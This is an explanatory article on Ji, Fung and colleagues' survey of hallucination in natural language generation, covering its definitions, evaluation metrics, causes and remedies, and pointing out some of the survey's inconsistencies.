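# The "Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation" by Ziwei Ji, Pascale Fung and Coauthors

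## What the survey covers and how it defines hallucination

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text by computer programs, such as news summaries, translations or chat replies. These programs often write fluent sentences that their input does not support, which researchers call hallucination. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2023), published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, reviews the research on why this happens, how to measure it and how to reduce it. All ten authors were at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Pascale Fung, the last author, directed the Center for Artificial Intelligence Research.

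In psychology, a hallucination is a perception that feels real although nothing outside the person corresponds to it. Ji and colleagues borrow the word because hallucinated text is similarly convincing. It reads as naturally as accurate text and seems to be based on the input, so readers rarely notice it at first glance. As examples of possible harm, they describe how a program could endanger a patient by inventing part of a patient summary or part of the translated instructions for a drug.

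### Plan and versions

By early 2022, researchers were studying hallucination in several branches of NLG, often using different terms, such as faithfulness, factual consistency, fidelity or adequacy. Each existing review covered a single task, either summarization or translation. The CAiRE team set out to cover all the major tasks together, so that researchers working on one could use findings from the others.

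The survey opens with a general part on definitions, causes, metrics, remedies and open problems. A chapter on each task follows, and most of these chapters cover definition, metrics, remedies and future work, in that order. The definition of hallucination depends on the source, meaning the input that a text should be true to, and that input varies from task to task.

| Task | What the program does | Source |
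|---|---|---|
| Abstractive summarization | Writes a short version of a document in new words | The document |
| Dialogue generation | Replies to a user, either to complete a job such as booking a hotel or to keep up an open-ended conversation | The dialogue history and any facts supplied with it |
| Generative question answering | Composes an answer, often several sentences long, from documents it has retrieved | The retrieved documents or, in one passage of the survey, world knowledge |
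| Data-to-text generation | Describes a table or database record in prose | The table or record |
| Machine translation | Renders a text in another language | The original text |
| Vision-language generation | Captions an image or answers questions about it | The image |

The survey has changed since its first release, so citations of it can refer to rather different documents. The team posted version 1 on the preprint server arXiv on February 8, 2022. Version 5, dated November 7, 2022, includes the chapter on vision-language generation. The 38-page journal article followed on March 3, 2023, in volume 55, issue 12. Its abstract lists the other five tasks but not vision-language generation, and its author list omits Wenliang Dai, whom the preprint credits. Version 6, dated February 19, 2024, adds a chapter, updated in January 2024, on large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text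 models behind chatbots. Version 7 is dated July 14, 2024.

These dates affect how to read the definitions, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about three weeks after version 5. Outside the LLM chapter, the survey mostly covers models trained for one task and given a definite input. Ji and coauthors could usually assume there was a source to compare the output with.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

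Ji and colleagues define hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. They divide it into intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

The division comes from earlier work on summarization, above all *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), by Joshua Maynez and colleagues at Google. It can be put more exactly with the notion of entailment: one text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. For a source S and a claim c in the output:

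- c is faithful if S entails c;
- c is an intrinsic hallucination if S entails that c is false;
- c is an extrinsic hallucination if S entails neither c nor its negation.

A single summary can contain all three kinds of claim, so the labels should apply to individual claims or phrases. For summarization, the survey counts a whole summary as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported span.

The survey illustrates intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination with a short news text about vaccines. The text reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine had started. A summary stating that the FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019 is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the text. Another summary states that China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. This is an extrinsic hallucination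 because the text mentions trials but does not connect them with China, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

The data-to-text example is a table of basketball results in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. The generated report gives their record as 18-4, which is an intrinsic error because it contradicts the table. The report also says that Houston has won two straight games and six of its last ten. This is extrinsic because the table has season totals but nothing about recent games.

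That second sentence also shows that the classification can depend on inference. Six wins in ten games would mean four losses, which is compatible with five losses over the season. If the program had written "four of its last ten", that would have implied six losses, which would contradict the table and make the hallucination intrinsic. No cell in the table mentions the last ten games, so someone who only looks for matching words and numbers would miss the contradiction.

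In the dialogue example, the source is a structured instruction for a booking system to tell the user that the Pickwick Hotel has a moderate price range. A reply that puts the hotel in a high price range contradicts the instruction, while one that places it in San Diego adds a location that the instruction does not contain. Ji and colleagues note that the hotel might well be there, but the location cannot be checked against the input.

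The same scheme applies to images, except that an object's visible absence counts as a contradiction, whereas a fact's absence from a news article does not. One of the survey's pictures shows a chest of drawers. A caption that mentions a mirror on top of the chest is an intrinsic hallucination, because the viewer can see that there is no mirror. A caption that mentions letters inside the drawers is extrinsic, because the picture does not show the inside.

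The survey defines intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination slightly differently from Maynez and colleagues. In their 2020 paper, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not provide. In the survey, a hallucination is intrinsic if the source contradicts it and extrinsic otherwise. Most examples fall into the same category under both definitions. An exception is a translation in the survey that turns "Mike goes to the bookstore on Thursday" into a sentence about Jerry not going. The name Jerry is not in the source, so the error would be extrinsic under the 2020 definition, but the survey classes it as intrinsic because the name is wrong.

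### Faithfulness and factuality

Ji and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness from factuality. Faithfulness means that the output agrees with the source. They treat it as the opposite of hallucination, so their review includes papers on faithfulness that never use the word "hallucination". Factuality means that the output agrees with the facts, but researchers have disagreed about which facts they mean. Maynez and colleagues mean facts about the world. Yue Dong and colleagues, who built a system for correcting summaries, used the source document as the standard, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. Ji and colleagues use Maynez and colleagues' definition because they consider it clearer to keep source knowledge separate from world knowledge.

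It is clearer, because under this usage a claim's relation to the source does not fix whether it is true. Six combinations are possible:

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports the claim | The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 | A summary repeats a mistake in the article |
| The source contradicts the claim (intrinsic) | A summary gives the right date where the article has a wrong one | The FDA rejected the vaccine in 2019 |
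| The source does neither (extrinsic) | China had started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | The Raffles Hotel is in the Central district of Hong Kong |

The two extrinsic examples come from the survey. Chinese researchers did begin a vaccine trial in March 2020, so the sentence about China is true, though still a hallucination. A booking system for Hong Kong might produce the sentence about the Raffles Hotel without any support in its database, and the hotel is actually in Singapore. Nobody could tell from the source alone which sentence is true.

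The survey does not treat every extrinsic hallucination as a fault. A summarizer that correctly adds who a politician is, or what a disease does, may produce a better summary than one that keeps to the article. Ji and colleagues call such content factual hallucination. They acknowledge that it can make a text more informative, but say that most researchers remain cautious about it because it cannot be checked against the source.

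A 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues supports this caution. They had people judge summaries of BBC news articles and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That figure comes from the summarizers of the time and a dataset of very short summaries, so it is not a reliable estimate for current models. But it shows that the usefulness of an extrinsic hallucination depends on how often the model's additions are correct, which the definition does not specify.

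How much hallucination people will accept also depends on the task. According to the survey, they tolerate very little in summarization and data-to-text generation, where the output is meant to convey what the input contains. They tolerate more in dialogue, especially open-ended chat, because a partner who only repeats what is already in the conversation is dull, but they still don't accept serious factual errors. If a user mentions tennis and the program replies that Novak Djokovic has been among the world's top ten singles players, the user may welcome the remark even though nothing in the input supports it.

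"Dialogue" is probably too broad a label for this purpose. A person booking a room has no use for an invented address, however engaging the reply, and the Pickwick and Raffles examples both come from this kind of system. Summarization is also less settled than the general statement suggests. In a later chapter, Ji and colleagues report that researchers disagree on whether factual hallucinations are desirable in summaries, and suggest that they could improve them. They propose letting developers adjust the level of hallucination for each application.

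### Where the survey departs from its own definitions

Question answering is the hardest task to fit to the survey's definitions. In the general part, Ji and colleagues write that research on this task deals mainly with intrinsic hallucination, with world knowledge as the source. A page later they adopt the distinction between source knowledge and world knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. If world knowledge is the source, faithfulness and factuality are the same property, so no hallucination can be factual. Extrinsic hallucination would then include only claims that nobody knows to be true or false.

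In practice, however, the examples in the chapter on question answering use Wikipedia pages as the source. Asked about the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a model answers that it is an index of 30 major US stock indexes. Wikipedia describes it as covering 30 prominent companies, so the error is intrinsic. Asked about the word "Sadducee", a model answers that it means a person who acts deceitfully, and gives a scheming politician as an example. The survey labels this answer extrinsic because it cannot be verified from the source documents. But the Sadducees were an ancient Jewish religious party, so if the source were world knowledge, the answer would contradict it and the error would be intrinsic.

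The chapter's practice seems better because an annotator can compare an answer with a fixed set of pages and reach a result that a colleague can reproduce. Two annotators relying on "world knowledge" may consult different parts of it. However, the chapter does not fully separate the two standards, since it also accepts human ratings of "factual correctness" as a measure of faithfulness.

A different slip occurs in section 6.1, where the team asks for metrics that can tell the two types apart. There a phrase is intrinsic if it is "wrong or nonsensical" and extrinsic if it does not exist in the source, whereas the definition in section 2.1 depends on whether the output contradicts the source, not on whether it is wrong. The Raffles sentence is both wrong and absent from the source, so it fits both categories in section 6.1 but is only extrinsic under section 2.1. An automatic classifier built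 from the later wording would have to check claims against the world before assigning either label, which is much harder than comparing them with the source.

The word "nonsensical" may explain part of the slip. It is in the survey's general definition of hallucination, but the two types in section 2.1 cover only unfaithful text. Gibberish is neither consistent nor inconsistent with anything, yet section 6.1 classifies it as intrinsic without explaining why.

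In version 1 of the survey, Ji, Fung and their coauthors held that the split between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination did not apply to translation, where researchers had their own categories. In later versions they apply it, for consistency with the other tasks. In their example, a translation that says Mike goes to the bookstore "happily" and "with his friend" is an extrinsic hallucination because the source mentions neither. But they report in the same chapter that most translation papers use "hallucination" only for output completely disconnected from the source. By that standard, the sentence about Mike is an ordinary mistranslation, because it still gives the correct person, place and day.

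Translation researchers meant something more drastic by hallucination. In one of the survey's examples, a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls becomes an English remark about blood moving the wheel of history. Vikas Raunak and colleagues call this type detached. They call another type oscillatory, in which the output repeats a phrase, as when a sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas becomes "has been in" repeated several times, followed by the United States.

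Applying the split to translation raises further problems. In a summary, an extrinsic addition may be true and helpful. In a translation it is a mistake whether or not Mike brought a friend, because the translator's task is only to convey the original. The chapter also counts output that stays mostly in the source language as hallucinatory. Such output fails as a translation, but neither type describes it, because it adds nothing to the source and contradicts nothing in it. Nor do the definitions fit output that stops abruptly, which the chapter also includes, because they cover what a text wrongly contains, not what it leaves out.

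Ji and colleagues depart furthest from the ordinary meaning of "hallucination" when they apply it to leaked private data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown that a suitable prompt can make a language model reproduce personal details from its training text, such as email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. Ji and colleagues count this as a form of hallucination under their definition, because the details do not appear in the input. But the leak is harmful because the details are correct, so making the model's output more factual would not prevent it and might make it worse.

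The definition assumes that the model works from a source, such as an article or a table. A short prompt is hardly a source in that sense. If it counts as one, nearly everything the model writes in reply is extrinsic hallucination, including correct answers, because the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to verify it. The LLM chapter in version 6 addresses this by widening the definition to cover departures from world knowledge as well as from the input.

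## How the survey says hallucination can be measured

Researchers usually score generated text automatically by counting the words and phrases it shares with a human-written reference text. The best-known scores of this kind are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization. Ji and colleagues consider them inadequate for measuring hallucination. A summary can match much of the reference and still contain unsupported material, since a wrong name or date changes only a word or two.

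As evidence, Ji, Fung and their coauthors state that 25% of the summaries from state-of-the-art systems contain hallucinations. The figure comes from *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019). For that paper, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers check summaries from a sample of 100 against the original CNN and Daily Mail articles. A summary counted as incorrect if at least one sentence contradicted the article or added something to it.

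| System | Incorrect summaries | ROUGE-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator with coverage (2017) | 8% | 39.5 |
| Hybrid extractive-abstractive system (2018) | 26% | 40.9 |
| Bottom-up summarization (2018) | 25% | 41.5 |

The 25% figure describes one system, the best of its time by ROUGE. The pointer-generator made about a third as many errors but had the lowest ROUGE score of the three. Falke and colleagues suspect that the newer systems made more mistakes because they rephrased more. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a better ROUGE score does not guarantee fewer hallucinations.

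Image captions have the same problem. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, discuss a caption that describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, although the picture shows no bench. CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions, gives this caption a score of 0.87, but gives 0.54 to one that mentions only the woman and the phone.

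### Overlap with the source

One remedy is to compare the output with the source as well. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, developed a metric called PARENT for texts that describe tables. It takes the generated text, the table and the reference. For every phrase g of one to four words in the generated text, the simpler version of PARENT computes

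w(g) = (number of words in g that occur in the table) / (number of words in g).

A phrase gets full credit if it occurs in the reference and w(g) otherwise. PARENT computes precision from these credits and combines it with recall, which reflects how much of the table, and of the supported part of the reference, the text includes.

Their example is a table about the drummer Michael Dahlquist, which gives his birthplace as Seattle but does not name his band. The reference says that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. Three generated texts give his name and dates correctly and differ only in what they say about his drumming:

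| Generated description | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| A drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| A drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the invented band first, and ROUGE ranks the correct mention of Seattle last. PARENT gives "Grateful Dead" no credit and gives "from Seattle" half credit because one of its two words is in the table.

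Dhingra and colleagues compared these scores with human preferences among the outputs of 16 systems. PARENT's average correlation with the human ranking was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for BLEU and −0.03 for ROUGE. PARENT was much less reliable at comparing individual texts, agreeing with the human choice for only about 60% of pairs, where guessing would achieve 50%.

PARENT also gives full credit to the word "Silkworm", although the table does not support it. Dhingra and colleagues accept this because a system given only the table is very unlikely to produce the name. The assumption is less safe for a language model whose training data may mention the band. A later variant, PARENT-T, drops the reference and uses only the table.

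Knowledge F1 applies the same idea to dialogue. It measures the word overlap between a program's reply and the passage that a person consulted when writing the original reply, so the dataset must record that passage. Friendly filler lowers the score even when it contains no factual claims, so a variant called Rare F1 counts only infrequent words.

Comparing words cannot show who did what. In one of the articles Falke and colleagues used, a duchess is due to give birth to her second child, which will make Prince George an older brother. The summary says that Prince George is due to give birth to her second child. All 13 words of the summary sentence occur in the source sentence, so a word-by-word comparison does not detect the error.

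### Extracted facts and generated questions

Metrics based on information extraction compare facts instead of words. A program reduces each text to triples of subject, relation and object. In the survey's example, the reference yields (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1963) and the generated text yields (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1961). The years differ, so the generated text counts as a hallucination under this metric. The metric would also catch the error about Prince George if the program extracted the right subject from both sentences.

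Extraction is often unreliable, though. An extractor that Dhingra and colleagues trained on Wikipedia biographies had an F-score of only 35%. A metric built on it still had an average correlation of 0.76 with human judgments of whole systems, perhaps because extraction errors often cancel out over many texts. This canceling would not help someone checking a single biography. Some researchers compare only named entities, which programs recognize more reliably, but this would miss the Prince George error because his name is in the article.

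Metrics based on question answering avoid explicit triples. One model generates questions and answers from the output, and another answers the same questions from the source. The score depends on how well the answers match. From the summary about Prince George, the first model might generate "Who is due to give birth?" with the answer "Prince George", whereas the second would answer "the duchess" from the article.

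The survey describes FEQA, QAGS and QuestEval in this way. According to *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), QuestEval also generates questions from the document, so it measures omissions as well. These metrics depend on two models that can make mistakes, and they miss any error that no question covers. Ji and colleagues add that a low score does not show which words are wrong.

### Entailment and the problem of long documents

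A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the first text is the source and the second is the output, the entailment probability can serve as a faithfulness score. Researchers liked this approach because large NLI datasets already existed, while labelled examples of hallucination were scarce.

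Early results were disappointing. Falke and colleagues took alternative summaries from the hybrid system and selected the one with the highest entailment score. With an NLI model called ESIM, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%.

The survey attributes the poor performance mainly to length, following work by Anshuman Mishra and colleagues. NLI datasets mostly pair short texts, whereas a news article may have 50 sentences or more. Laban and colleagues give an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. Given both texts whole, an NLI model puts the probability of entailment at 0.91. Their method, SummaC, instead runs the model on every pair of sentences:

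| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simple version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column and averages them, which gives 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the score would be 0.985. A trained version uses all the values in each column. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, about five points better than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing would give 50%.

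However, length cannot explain Falke and colleagues' result. They had already split the texts into sentences, taken the highest value for each summary sentence and averaged these values, as the simple version of SummaC does. They attribute the result to NLI models being poorly suited to news text and relying too much on shared words. For example, one article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection. All five of their models gave a probability of at least 96% to the false statement that the house "was built for inspection". Better models seem to help. On a validation sample, BERT, the strongest model, reduced incorrect selections from 42% to 28%, while ESIM only reduced them to 39%.

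Because SummaC splits the text into sentences, it may also give a low score to a faithful summary sentence that combines facts from two parts of an article, since no single document sentence entails it. Averaging can also hide an error in a long summary. For example, nine sentences that score 0.98 and one that scores 0.04 average 0.89.

### Synthetic errors and paired language models

Entailment in NLI datasets differs slightly from faithfulness. Ji and colleagues note that, given "Putin is president", an annotator might label "Putin is U.S. president" as either entailed or neutral. It should clearly count as unfaithful, because the source does not mention the US. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers specifically to detect hallucination.

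FactCC, by Wojciech Kryściński and colleagues, is a classifier trained on artificial examples. A program creates consistent examples by paraphrasing sentences and inconsistent ones by altering them, for instance by adding a negation. FactCC predicts whether a summary sentence is consistent with the document and marks the supporting passage or the error. It outperformed classifiers trained on general NLI and fact-checking data. But summarizers do not necessarily make the mistakes that the program inserts. Laban and colleagues mention that a related system for correcting summaries, also trained on rule-based errors, worked poorly on real errors.

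Another method compares two language models, one trained only on the target texts and the other on both the sources and the targets. If the first model assigns a word a higher probability than the second does, the metric labels the word as hallucinated. The score is the number of hallucinated words divided by the total number of words in the text.

In the basketball report with the wrong record of 18-4, the model without the table might give "4" a probability of 0.2, and the model with the table only 0.01, so the metric would flag the "4". The metric works only if the second model has learned to follow its source. If many of its training texts contain unsupported details, it may give such details a high probability too, and the metric will miss them.

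### Two formulas for particular tasks

Systems for tasks such as hotel booking receive their content as slots, for example a name and a price range. The survey gives the slot error rate as

(p + q) / N,

where p is the number of missing slots, q the number of redundant ones and N the number of slots in the instruction. The instruction in the Pickwick Hotel example has two slots, the name and the price range, so N = 2. A reply that includes both but also places the hotel in San Diego has p = 0 and q = 1, and its rate is 0.5. A reply that adds nothing but omits the price range also gets 0.5, so the rate does not distinguish an invention from an omission.

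For image captions, the survey recommends CHAIR, the metric of Rohrbach and colleagues, but it prints the formula incorrectly. It divides the number of hallucinated objects by the number of objects "in ground truth", meaning those actually in the picture. The original is

CHAIRi = (number of hallucinated objects) / (number of all objects mentioned).

The caption with the bench mentions three objects (a woman, a phone and a bench), and one of them is hallucinated. Its score is therefore 1/3, or 0.33, the value Rohrbach and colleagues report. Under the survey's formula, the same caption would score 0.5 if the picture contained two objects and 0.1 if it contained ten, so it would seem more accurate just because the picture had more objects in it.

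The survey explains CHAIRi as the fraction of objects in the caption that are hallucinated, which fits the original formula. The mistake may come from *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022), by Wenliang Dai and others on the same team. That paper prints the correct denominator but describes it as "all golden objects", which usually means those in the ground truth. Later papers, such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), have kept the original formula.

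A companion score, CHAIRs, is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. It ranged from 7.4% to 17.7% for the systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested on the standard test set. Both scores cover only 80 types of object, which don't include mirrors, so neither would count the imaginary mirror on the chest of drawers in the survey's example.

### Metrics for large language models

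The 2024 chapter on LLMs divides metrics into those that need a reference and those that do not. Here, "reference" means a trusted source of facts, such as Wikipedia or a verified answer, rather than a target text written by a person.

Many reference-dependent metrics are sets of questions with known answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. When asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, GPT-3 answered that global warming is a hoax. Models easily memorize what appears often in their training text, so other benchmarks cover little-known facts (PopQA, Head-to-Tail), recent events (RealTimeQA) or medicine (Med-HALT).

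For longer answers, *FActScore* (2023) describes a method that splits a text into short independent statements and calculates the share that a knowledge source supports. For example, a biography of the actor Doug Sheehan in *HalluEntity* (2025) yields 11 statements. Only the one about his birthplace is false, so the score is 10/11, or about 0.91. *HalluEntity* also marks the words that are wrong, "Santa Monica, California".

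Checking statements separately can miss errors in how they fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) discusses people who share a name, such as the painter Gavin Hamilton, born in 1723, and the cricketer of the same name, born in 1974. A biography that merged the two men could consist entirely of statements that Wikipedia supports.

Reference-free metrics use only the model's own output. Some use the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, assuming that these are lower when it hallucinates. The score depends on how the metric combines them. If three words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.67 but the minimum is 0.2. A word may also have a low probability simply because the model could have phrased the same fact in several ways.

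Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, so other metrics measure how well a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. If it gives Brad Pitt's birth year as 1963, 1961 and 1958, at least two of the answers are wrong. But agreement does not prove that an answer is right, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. Ji and colleagues consider agreement more reliable than word probabilities but less reliable than checking against a reference. Researchers can test these detectors on datasets such as HaluEval.

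### One score for both types of hallucination

Ji and colleagues complain that most metrics give a single score for both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. They want metrics that first locate the unsupported words and then classify them. HalluEntity locates unsupported words, but it labels words only as true or false.

NLI models seem well suited to the second part because their three possible results (entailment, contradiction and neither) correspond to faithful claims, intrinsic hallucinations and extrinsic hallucinations. But the standard version of SummaC uses only the entailment probability. Laban and colleagues also merged the two types of hallucination in a dataset that labelled them separately, because most of its extrinsic hallucinations were false anyway. Ignoring the distinction is reasonable for a warning system, but a developer would need it to tell whether a model misread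 the source or added something unsupported.

### Human raters

Because automatic metrics are imperfect, the survey treats human judgment as the standard for testing them. Raters either score a text for hallucination or compare it with another text, but they do not always agree. Falke and colleagues had to combine the labels of nine crowdworkers to reach a kappa of 0.74 with annotators from their own lab. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the study by Dhingra and colleagues, individual workers judged whether a table supported its reference text. Their kappa was only 0.30, and they sometimes disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer from the table.

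In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (2025), Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Most compared the output with the source, as the survey recommends, while only seven papers used external knowledge. For 11 papers, the reviewers could not tell what the raters had compared the output with. Five papers gave no definition of hallucination, and one told raters to mark any text with something incorrect in it, as well as gibberish.

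Reporting was often poor as well. Of the 64 evaluations, 27 gave no figure for agreement between raters, 18 did not provide their guidelines and 37 did not report what the raters earned. Only eight included all ten details that the reviewers considered essential. Only two reported low agreement, possibly because other researchers who found it did not report it. The reviewers did not measure agreement on their own coding, although two of them rechecked all of it.

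These gaps also affect automatic metrics, because a high correlation with human ratings means little if nobody knows what the raters were judging. A shrinking share of papers on hallucination mention human evaluation. Schmidtová and colleagues found one that used an LLM as the judge in 2023 and 40 in 2024. They warn that researchers still need human ratings to validate an LLM judge on each new task or dataset.

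## What the survey says causes hallucination and what reduces it

Ji and colleagues trace hallucination to the data a model learns from and to the way it learns and generates text. They sort the remedies into the same two groups, but rarely match a particular remedy with a particular cause.

### Training texts that go beyond their source

A model learns to write by imitating reference texts. If many references contain details that their sources lack, the model learns to add such details too. Ji and colleagues call this mismatch source-reference divergence and consider it the main data-related cause of hallucination.

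The survey's main example is WikiBio, a dataset for training programs to turn the infobox of a Wikipedia biography into a sentence. Its creators automatically took the first sentence of each article as the reference. Dhingra and colleagues found that 62% of the references they checked contained information missing from the infobox, such as the name of Michael Dahlquist's band. The figure is approximate because their crowdworkers often disagreed. In the same study, people preferred the best program's sentences to Wikipedia's own, partly because the researchers had told them to count unsupported information as a fault even if it was true.

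The sentence about Dahlquist shows how the main data remedies differ:

- **Rewriting.** An annotator deletes the band and keeps the rest. Annotators can also write a new sentence from scratch, but such sentences tend to lack variety.
- **Filtering.** A program scores each pair of source and reference for hallucination and discards the worst. This could remove the whole sentence, although the infobox supports his name, dates and occupation.
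- **Correcting the source.** A program extracts facts from the reference and adds the band to the infobox. This works mainly for structured data, which is easier to edit than prose.
- **Adding knowledge.** The system retrieves a text about the band and supplies it with the infobox. The model must then combine sources that differ in format and wording.

Ji and colleagues recommend automatic cleaning for datasets with low or moderate noise. WikiBio is too noisy for this, since strict filtering would leave only 38% of the pairs. Cleaning also does not suit open-ended conversation, where people naturally offer opinions and facts that are not in the input.

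In *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried rewriting on a large scale. They paired tables and sentences from Wikipedia and asked annotators to highlight the cells that supported each sentence, delete whatever the table didn't support and replace unclear pronouns. Other annotators then corrected the grammar. One original sentence mentioned that the sprinter Gabriele Becker had won a German under-23 title before the 1995 World Championships. The table listed only international competitions, so the annotators removed the title and kept only that she competed at the championships, individually and in the relay. On average, the sentences shrank from 26.6 to 17.4 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

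The resulting dataset has about 120,000 training examples, but models trained on it still hallucinated. One wrote that the rugby team Western Province had won 17–6 when it had lost by that score. Human raters found 76.2% of the better model's sentences faithful, compared with 93.6% of the references. Ji and colleagues take such results as evidence that clean data alone does not prevent hallucination.

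However, *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) reports frequent faults in the inputs, and earlier researchers had noticed that annotators did not always highlight the cells a sentence needed. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from the data.

### Errors in reading and writing

Most systems in the survey have an encoder, which turns the source into numbers, and a decoder, which uses them to write the output word by word. Ji and colleagues describe five ways these systems can go wrong.

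An encoder may learn false associations and so misrepresent the source. Some researchers add a second encoder for facts extracted from the document. Others train the model on a related task at the same time, such as judging whether one text entails another.

A decoder may also attend to the wrong part of the source and mix up similar things. In one of the survey's dialogues, the source lists Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, and the program generates a reply about liking "Roger Nadal". Researchers have changed the attention mechanism to favor relevant parts of the source and added a planning step, in which the model selects the facts and their order before generating text. For the basketball report, a plan might list the team's name, wins and losses.

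Random sampling is a third cause. To make text more varied, many systems choose each word at random from the few most probable ones. Nouha Dziri and colleagues found more hallucination with this method. Ji and colleagues suspect that the randomness itself is responsible, but present this as a conjecture. One remedy reduces the randomness as a sentence progresses. Another, uncertainty-aware beam search, keeps several partial sentences and ranks possible next words by

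log p − λu,

where p is the probability of the word, u the model's uncertainty and λ the weight of the penalty. Suppose one word has log p = −0.5 and u = 0.6, while another has log p = −0.7 and u = 0.1. With λ = 0.5, their scores are −0.80 and −0.75, so the search prefers the less probable but safer word.

Exposure bias arises because the model learns to predict each word after a correct beginning, but in use it has to continue from its own words. If it wrongly gives Brad Pitt's birth year as 1961, it may then calculate his age from that year. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by letting the model write its own text during training and rewarding good results. For a hotel-booking system, the reward can depend on whether the reply contains the right slots. In summarization, one team combined ROUGE with a test of whether another model could answer questions from the summary. These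 rewards have the same weaknesses as the metrics they use, so a model can learn to score well without becoming more faithful.

Finally, a model may rely on parametric knowledge, which it stored during pretraining, even when the source contradicts that knowledge. Some researchers add a control code to the input to set how closely the model follows the source. Katja Filippova used a similar code for noisy data. She estimated the amount of hallucination in each training text and gave the model this estimate with the input, so that users could later request a low level. With this method, the Dahlquist sentence could stay in the dataset.

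Other systems correct the text after generation, whatever caused the error. For example, they replace unsupported names or choose the draft whose numbers best match the source.

| Remedy | Cost or difficulty named in the survey |
|---|---|
| Encoding extra facts | The added facts differ in form and meaning from the original source |
| Training on several tasks | Developers must choose suitable tasks, and optimization becomes harder |
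| Planning | Errors can grow between the plan and the text, and the output may be less diverse |
| Restricted or uncertainty-aware decoding | The text may be less fluent or diverse |
| Reinforcement learning | The range of possible outputs is huge, so training may not settle on a good solution |
| Control codes | Training may require annotated data |
| Correction after generation | The corrected text is often ungrammatical |

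Ji and colleagues do not compare these methods on a common test, so readers cannot tell which of them are worth the cost.

### Translation and question answering

A remedy that works for one task may be useless for another. In translation, the source already contains nearly everything the output should convey, so retrieving more facts would do little to reduce hallucination. The survey links noisy training data to translations that are repetitive or detached from the source. In such data, many sentence pairs do not match, or several different sentences share one translation.

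Filtering suits this kind of noise because a translation model learns little from a mismatched pair, so deleting one loses less useful data than deleting a mostly accurate biography. Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt used two translation models trained on clean data to score noisy pairs and penalized those on which the models disagreed. Other researchers add altered sentences to the training data, for instance with a common word inserted at the beginning, so that small changes to the input do not disrupt the model's output. Developers must know which type of hallucination their model produces before they choose between these methods.

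A question-answering system usually has to find a source before it can write an answer. If the retriever returns an irrelevant page, the generator can follow that page faithfully and still give a wrong answer. Suppose the retriever finds a suitable page for 80% of questions and the generator uses such pages correctly 90% of the time. The system then answers 72% of questions correctly from its sources, and even a perfect generator could not raise this above 80%.

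Researchers have therefore worked on both parts. Some combine several knowledge sources, which helps only if good ones exist. Others train the system to extract the relevant passage before it answers, which requires an additional model. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to browse the web and used human feedback to improve its answers. Ji and colleagues call this approach promising but say it depends on how developers process the feedback.

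### Remedies for large language models

The 2024 chapter covers methods for general-purpose models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ji and colleagues report that the hallucination rate fell from 41% to 21% on closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the input.

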